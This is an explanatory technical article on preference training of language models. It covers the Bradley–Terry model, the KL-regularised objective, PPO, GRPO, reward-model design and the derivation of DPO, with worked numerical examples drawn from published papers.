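# Preference-based alignment of language models with DPO or PPO, using human or LLM labels

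## What preference training is and how its parts fit together

Preference training is a late stage in training a chat model. Developers gather pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or another language model mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the chat model to make it more likely to write answers like the ones marked better. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through it. The stage is best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) uses the wider term "learning from preference feedback", since some versions use no human labels and others use no reinforcement learning.

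Preference training is one of three methods that developers now apply after pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Developers use preference training for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone, tact, judgement about what to refuse, and how well an answer fits the request.

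### Why comparisons follow examples

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. The resulting model can reproduce many facts, but it only continues the text it is given. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced the right name, then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through all the later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped. Fortune (2022) described a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-3. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get more phrases like the request.

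SFT fixes much of this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as before. It picks up the question-and-answer format and starts to follow instructions. But imitation has faults that more examples don't fix. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the loss treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as errors of the same kind. The loss also rewards the model for imitating any poor examples in the set. An example shows only what to write, while a comparison also shows what to avoid, as Lambert notes, and applies to the answer as a whole.

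Another, practical reason is that people can often recognise good work that they could not produce themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built their method on this ability and applied it to simulated robots with too many joints for a human to steer by hand. Marks out of ten would use the same ability, but in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

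Preference training gives a large gain over imitation. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from length. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is better known for finding that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but that comparison mixes the effects of SFT and preference training. A comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that had SFT alone separates them better, and InstructGPT's answers won about 73% of the time.

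Preference training adds little knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the whole procedure used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, and mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Ivison and colleagues later trained one model on 14 different preference datasets. The best dataset raised scores for truthfulness and instruction following by more than 8 points, while scores for factual knowledge barely changed.

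### One preference pair, from prompt to label

Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts. In one, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He and his date will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous. This post is the prompt, and two models each summarise it. In the shorter summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. In the longer one, he is going on his first ever date tomorrow, by bicycle, is nervous and excited, and would like tips.

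A labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the one that would better inform someone who never sees the post. Suppose she picks the longer one because it mentions that this is his first date. The dataset gains one preference pair, consisting of the prompt, the longer summary as the chosen answer, and the shorter one as the rejected answer. The pair doesn't record her reasons or how much better she thought the longer summary was.

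Developers rarely collect pairs one at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, after an SFT stage that used about 13,000. Ivison and colleagues list datasets in which language models, rather than people, wrote the answers or made the judgements, and others that infer preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

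Which model wrote the answers matters a good deal. On-policy answers are sampled from the policy, which is the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy answers come from another model or an earlier version. Song (2026) describes the tradeoff in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. Off-policy answers take little compute to obtain and can come from a stronger model, but much of the training then goes into answers the policy would rarely write. On-policy answers avoid this mismatch, but they have to be generated constantly and can make training somewhat unstable when the samples are poor.

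Authors use "offline" and "online" in two ways. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF online when developers can collect new preference labels during training. Ivison and colleagues call it online when the model samples new answers during training, even if a reward model fitted long ago scores them. A run that samples new answers but never collects new labels is therefore offline under the first definition and online under the second. The second definition is better suited to comparing DPO with PPO. Under it, offline training uses answers fixed in advance, semi-online training samples new ones at intervals, and online training samples them at every step.

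### From a label to a number: the Bradley–Terry model

A label is a bare choice, and training needs a quantity to push up or down. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

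P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

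Fitting the model means inferring rewards from choices. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the longer summary, which the labeller chose, currently has a reward 1 higher than the shorter one, the predicted probability of that choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If its reward is 1 lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two rewards harder towards the order the labeller chose. PPO-based methods use this loss to train a separate reward model, which then scores new answers. DPO applies the same loss to the policy, with a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities.

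Under this assumption, only differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Each answer gets a single score, so the rewards can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When the gap between two rewards is large, the predicted choice becomes almost certain, although real labellers sometimes choose the other answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which capped the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

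Disagreement between labellers is considerable. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The match with the 73% above is a coincidence. Two people who each choose the better answer with a probability of 0.73 agree on only 61% of such pairs, so some of the pairs in that dataset must have had gaps above 1, if the model holds at all.)

### The shared objective and its solution

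With rewards in hand, one could train the policy to earn as much reward as possible. Ziegler and colleagues warned that without a constraint this leads to incoherent text. The reward model has seen only answers of a certain kind, and its scores mean little for text far outside that range. The standard remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, as a reference model, and to charge the policy for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective that PPO-based methods and DPO share as:

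maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. It also preserves some variety, since without it all the probability would go to a single best-scoring answer. Song's 2026 survey still starts from this objective.

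The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by e raised to the power reward/β, and rescale.

In a small example, a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) at β = 1 gives 0.5 × e = 1.36, 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing these products by their sum, 3.14, gives the policy's probabilities. At β = 0.5 the exponents double, and the products become 3.69, 0.30 and 10.92.

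| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Answer C has the highest reward and gains the most probability, but at β = 1 it barely overtakes A, which started with more than twice C's probability. Halving β gives the reward more weight. C then gains so much that A loses half of its starting probability, even though A's reward is above the reference model's average of 0.9.

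At β = 1, the policy given by the formula scores higher than both the reference model and a policy that always gives answer C. Its average reward is 1.375 and its KL penalty is 0.232, for a total of 1.143. The reference model has an average reward of 0.9 and no penalty. Always giving answer C yields the full reward of 2, but the penalty is log(1/0.2) = 1.609, which leaves 0.391.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real answers, because it sums over every text the model could write. Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of only 24 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,257 allows more than 10^112 of them. The formula therefore defines a target that an algorithm has to approach by training. In a test with a known reward, their PPO runs were still well short of the optimum after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

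### From simulated robots to DPO

The method began outside language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to their choices and used it to train agents. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its writing style. Summarising went less well. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers rewarded them for it, apparently because they relied on copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

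Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, better-trained labellers and about 65,000 comparisons, and people preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summarisation to the varied prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. Their sequence of SFT, reward model training and PPO became the standard recipe, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the closed-form solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them drop both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. They tested the resulting method, DPO, on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

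Developers now disagree on which optimiser to use and where the preference labels should come from. With PPO or a similar method, they fit a reward model and then train the policy on its own sampled answers, which the reward model scores. With DPO, they train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The labels can come from people or from a language model acting as judge, and either optimiser works with either kind of label.

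## The case for a reward model and PPO

The first argument for a separate reward model is that labels are scarce. People can compare only so many answers, but a model trained to predict their choices can score as many new ones as the developer has computing time for. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, ran PPO on 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels.

Developers can also test a reward model before relying on it, and use it for other purposes. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of unseen labellers, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. The team also used reward scores to choose which version of the SFT model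 to keep.

PPO then trains the policy on answers it currently writes. If the policy starts padding its answers during training, the new samples will include the padding, and a good reward model will score them lower. A fixed set of pairs may contain no example of the problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives some evidence that fresh samples matter. It compares two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. One run used solutions from the frozen SFT model, and the other used solutions from the model as it trained. The two runs performed similarly at first, when the models were still nearly identical, but the run with fresh solutions did clearly better later.

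Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They noticed that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO, and suspected that academics were running PPO badly. They also argue that a reward model and DPO can both misjudge answers unlike those in the preference data, but that PPO samples such answers during training, so the KL penalty can act on them.

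### Training the reward model

A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this layer in their SFT model with one that outputs a single number. The resulting model takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a reward. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got much better validation accuracy by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch, and they only had to run each answer through the model once.

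The InstructGPT paper used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable. It shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

### From a sampled answer to an advantage

*ReaL* (2024), a paper on faster RLHF training, breaks one round of PPO into six calls on four models. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each complete answer, the reference model computes its own probability of writing the same tokens, and the value model predicts the reward. The last two calls train the policy and the value model.

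PPO usually applies the KL penalty at each token. The penalty is β · log(π / π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that token. If β is 0.1, the policy's probability is 0.4 and the reference model's is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The penalties for all the tokens in an answer sum to β times the log ratio for the whole answer, so on average they equal the penalty in the shared objective. The reward model's score is added only at the last token.

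A single score for a 300-token answer carries little information about which tokens helped, and a reward of 1 may be excellent on a hard prompt but poor on an easy one. The value model deals with both problems by predicting, at every point in the answer, the total reward still to come. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model. Training then reduces the squared error between the value model's predictions and the rewards that follow.

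The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the value model had predicted. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write as:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here s_t is the prompt plus the answer so far, V is the value model's prediction, r_t is the reward received at token t, and γ discounts later rewards. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. Suppose an answer has three tokens and a final reward of 1, with γ = 1 and no KL charge.

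| Token | Value model's prediction before the token | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0, each token gets credit only for the change in prediction it caused. The second token lowered the prediction from 0.5 to 0.4, so PPO makes it less likely, even though the answer ended well. This is useful if the predictions are good, but misleading otherwise. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before it. This relies less on the value model, but randomness in the later tokens adds noise to the credit for the earlier ones.

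### The clipped update

PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones. Sampling is expensive, so developers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy uses the probability ratio ρ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. For each token, PPO maximises:

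min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function holds ρ within a range, and a common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it, and earlier steps on the same batch have raised that to 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. If the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. PPO uses the smaller term, 1.2. Small changes in the ratio don't change this value, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to updates from this batch. The token's probability can still rise further, because updates for other tokens change the same network.

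With an advantage of −1 and the same ratio, the unclipped term is −1.3 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. Taking the minimum therefore stops PPO from moving a probability too far in the direction the advantage favors, while still letting it reverse a move in the wrong direction.

The clip limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

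Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip at ε = 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty in its place. With neither, it averaged −0.39, which was below zero because of a very low score on one task. These policies had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the exact numbers don't carry over to language models. Some language model runs barely use the clip. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, took only one gradient step per batch, and the ratio is still 1 at the first step, so the clip has no effect.

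### Four models in memory

| Model | Where it comes from | What it must keep in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Copy of the SFT model, then trained | Parameters, gradients and optimiser state |
| Value model | Copy of the reward model, then trained | Parameters, gradients and optimiser state |
| Reward model | Trained on preference pairs, then frozen | Parameters |
| Reference model | Frozen copy of the SFT model | Parameters |

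*Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes where each of the four models comes from, and *HybridFlow* (2024) describes what each must store. *HybridFlow* puts the weights of a 70-billion-parameter policy at 140 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. The two trained models, the policy and the value model, need much more memory than their weights alone because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With the weight and its gradient, a trained model stores at least four numbers per parameter, while a frozen model stores one. If all four models are the same size, they store at least ten numbers per parameter in total, four of them for the value model. The models can also differ in size, as in InstructGPT, whose largest policy had 175 billion parameters and whose value model had 6 billion.

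*OpenRLHF* (2024) profiled PPO training of Llama 2 7B and found that sampling answers took about 80% of the time, because the policy has to generate tokens one after another. Using a smaller value model, or none, saves memory but does not reduce sampling time.

### Dropping the value model

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. The paper's reasons are that the value model is usually about as large as the policy and that it is hard to train well, since it must predict a reward at every token when the reward model scores only the last one. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

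Suppose four answers receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and feeds it into PPO's clipped objective. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, which keeps the advantage calculation simple.

The baseline now depends on the sample. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes an alternative to the clip, points out that the baseline varies with group size, reward diversity and even the convention for computing the standard deviation. (Dividing by one less than the group size, as statisticians often do, would turn the 1.41 above into 1.22.) Developers compensate with large groups. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and Lambert notes that GRPO typically runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO. GRPO also learns nothing from a group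 whose answers all get the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) works around this on mathematical proofs by storing samples with nonzero advantages until they fill a batch.

GRPO spread largely through reasoning training, where a program marks each final answer right or wrong. Several attempts at the same problem then give a fairly reliable baseline that takes little compute, and no learned reward model is needed. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent reasoning and agent systems, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, do without a value model. DeepSeek also used GRPO for general chat training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising benchmark scores, though the comparison is DeepSeek's own. GRPO still needs a reward model where a program can't check the answers. Its success therefore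 weakens the case for the value model but has little effect on the case for a separate scorer and fresh samples.

Li and colleagues think developers gave up on the value model too soon. They trained one on mathematics problems until it could rank a correct attempt above an incorrect attempt at the same problem about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for a rule that prefers the shorter attempt. They then froze the value model and used its score as the reward for training a policy. This policy performed as well as one trained with PPO on checked answers, but training the value model had already required about 560,000 checked answers. The method also required a correction for length, because a policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning.

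### Is PPO too unstable?

People often complain that PPO has many settings and fails when they are wrong. Xu and colleagues' ablation partly confirms this. They trained CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels, and measured pass@5, the share of problems solved by at least one of five attempts. They also trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about dialogue, and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. The baseline used batches of 64, and each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

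| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving-average reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Baseline PPO cut the model's performance on introductory problems by more than half. Advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages to a standard size, restored it to roughly the SFT level. PPO beat SFT on these problems only when large batches were used as well. The last change updates the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference model can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks.

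In the dialogue column, by contrast, the baseline already achieved 94% of the total gain, and the three changes added little. The difference may come from the reward used for coding. On APPS, a program received 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise, so a small batch could contain a few large rewards or none, which would make the updates vary widely. That would also explain why normalisation and larger batches helped so much there. The coding results can establish less about preference training, because the reward came from test cases rather than a learned reward model.

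Even with the full recipe, PPO didn't improve on SFT for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, scoring 29.4% on introductory problems against 30.0%. It gained 2.7 points over SFT at 13 billion parameters and 5.8 at 34 billion.

Li and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis two years later. In their early runs, which took 2 to 16 gradient steps per batch, the policy's output either became nearly deterministic or grew steadily more random. Both problems eased when they took a single step on each full batch of 1,024 answers. They conclude that the updates, not the value model, had caused the instability. Their policy had 4 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics, but the agreement with Xu and colleagues is encouraging. PPO can be stable, but a developer who picks the wrong settings may end up with a worse model than they started with.

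### What makes a reward model a good teacher

PPO depends on the reward model, so developers need a way to tell a good one from a bad one. The standard test is accuracy, the share of labelled pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. But accuracy is an unreliable guide. Ivison and colleagues found that reward models with better test scores barely improved the policy outside mathematics.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. The policy learns from differences between the rewards of answers it is likely to write. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all of those answers nearly the same score, which leaves the policy with almost no gradient. They call the spread of these scores the reward variance, and prove that the time needed to raise the average reward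 by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels in place of human judgement. The reward models differed in the share of their training pairs that came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but with small gaps between the scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

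| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Over the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect reward model even beat training directly on ArmoRM's scores. After one pass, the policy's real improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because the experiment covered only a handful of reward models and one of them was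 built to be accurate and unhelpful. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because with an imperfect reward model, real improvement levels off sooner and can reverse, a problem known as over-optimisation.

One practical lesson is to train the reward model on answers from the policy it will be used to train. A developer choosing from the table by accuracy on a public dataset would have picked the UltraFeedback model, but the model trained on the policy's own answers had twice the variance and was more accurate on the text it would score during PPO. *DeepSeekMath* describes keeping the reward model up to date as the policy changes by generating new training data from the current policy, mixing in 10% of the old data, and continuing training.

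The same results qualify the claim that reward models are reusable. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, and the model that worked best depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it did not produce the largest real gains because it was inaccurate.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

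The reward models described so far are discriminative: they output a number directly. *GRAM-R²* (2025) defines a generative reward model as one that produces its verdict as text, with or without an explanation first. It is in effect an LLM trained as a judge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that generative reward models generalize better to data unlike their training set. This would be useful in PPO, where the policy's answers keep drifting away from the labelled ones.

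Several teams have applied reasoning-training methods to these models. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first train their model to imitate high-quality chains of reasoning about which answer is better, then apply reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can check. *Think-RM* (2025) uses much the same two steps with longer reasoning, while *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses no example reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that their model outperforms much larger models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter discriminative reward model, by up to 4.9% on average across three benchmarks.

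DeepSeek's reward model, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), generates principles for judging the answers, critiques each answer against them and scores it. Repeating this process and combining the scores by vote improves the result. With enough repetitions, the 27-billion-parameter model outperformed models of up to 671 billion parameters that were run only once.

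The extra computation is a serious drawback during PPO, because sampling already takes up most of the training time and a reward model that writes out its reasoning must also generate text for every answer. A model that only compares pairs is even harder to use with GRPO, since a group of 8 answers has 28 pairs to compare and a group of 64 has 2,016. DeepSeek's model avoids this by scoring answers individually.

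Most of the reported gains are in benchmark accuracy, which Razin and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of how fast a policy improves. *Reward Reasoning Model* also uses its reward model to train policies, with good results. A fuller test would measure how much these models' scores vary across a given policy's answers, since GRPO learns nothing when a coarse scale gives every answer in a group the same score.

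## The case for training directly on preference pairs

Advocates of DPO accept the objective it shares with PPO, high reward with a KL penalty, but object to how PPO pursues it. A PPO developer fits a reward model, then spends most of the computation searching for the policy that this reward model implies. The objective's closed-form solution already gives the best policy for each reward, and it also works in reverse, so one can calculate the reward for which a given policy would be best. Advocates therefore consider a separate reward model unnecessary, because fitting the policy to the labelled pairs fits the reward at the same time. This is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

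DPO is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, so it samples no answers during training. It needs two models, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to code and steadier to train. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" models had only been through SFT. Developers took until about that autumn to find the right data and settings for DPO, and then models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made it popular. Lambert now thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, since most labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better ones.

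### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the closed-form solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute for any policy: run the policy and the reference model over the answer, add up each model's log-probabilities for the tokens, and subtract. The second term is out of reach, because nobody can compute Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the difference is:

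r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = [β log(π*(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) + β log Z(x)]

Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so both brackets contain the same β log Z(x) and it cancels. The sigmoid of what remains is the probability that a labeller picks y_c. The last step puts the policy being trained, π, in place of the unknown π*, and takes the negative log of that probability as the loss:

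loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the model's score replaced by the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

In the earlier example with three possible answers, the rewards were 1, 0 and 2, and Z(x) at β = 1 was 3.14. Dividing the best policy's probabilities by the reference model's and taking logs gives −0.14, −1.14 and 0.86. Each is the original reward minus log 3.14, which is 1.14. Subtracting one answer's value from another's cancels that term and leaves the difference between their rewards.

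Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds generally, under mild assumptions. Shifting the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount changes neither the best policy nor the predicted choices. For any reward function, DPO can represent one that differs from it only by such shifts, so the implicit reward can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the derivation also assumes the policy is flexible enough to match the closed-form solution.

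Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to argue why PPO can be unstable. They rewrote PPO's objective as matching π*, which subtracts β log Z(x) from the reward. This term works as a baseline because it reflects how well the reference model's answers to the prompt tend to score. Omitting it doesn't change the best policy but can make the gradient very noisy. PPO gets its baseline from a value model that is itself hard to train, while DPO compares two answers to the same prompt and needs no baseline. The argument is weaker against GRPO, which also does without a value model.

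### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is:

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) · [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the largest weights.

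The table gives four cases at β = 0.1. A log-ratio is log(π / π_ref) for the whole answer, and the margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios.

| Log-ratio of chosen answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | Margin | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
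| +15 | −15 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Every pair starts in the first row, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. In the second row, the chosen answer is e², or 7.4, times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is one-twentieth as likely. The policy has already moved a long way, but multiplying the gap of 5 by 0.1 leaves a margin of only 0.5. The predicted preference is therefore 62%, the loss is 0.47 and the weight is 0.38. Suppose one update takes the log-ratios to +2.5 and −3.5. The margin becomes 0.6, the prediction 65% and the loss 0.44, and the weight falls to 0.35, so the next push on this pair is slightly weaker. (Only the gap enters the loss, which can also fall while both answers become less likely.)

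Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weighting. This is plausible because a log-probability has no lower limit, so a constant push down on the rejected answer would never stop.

The table also helps explain β. At β = 0.5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 2.5, a prediction of 92% and a weight of 0.08, so the pair has little further effect on training. A small β lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the weight becomes small. Lambert adds that the dataset and β determine in advance how far DPO will move the policy, whereas online reinforcement learning applies a KL penalty to each new sample, sometimes with a strength that is adjusted during training.

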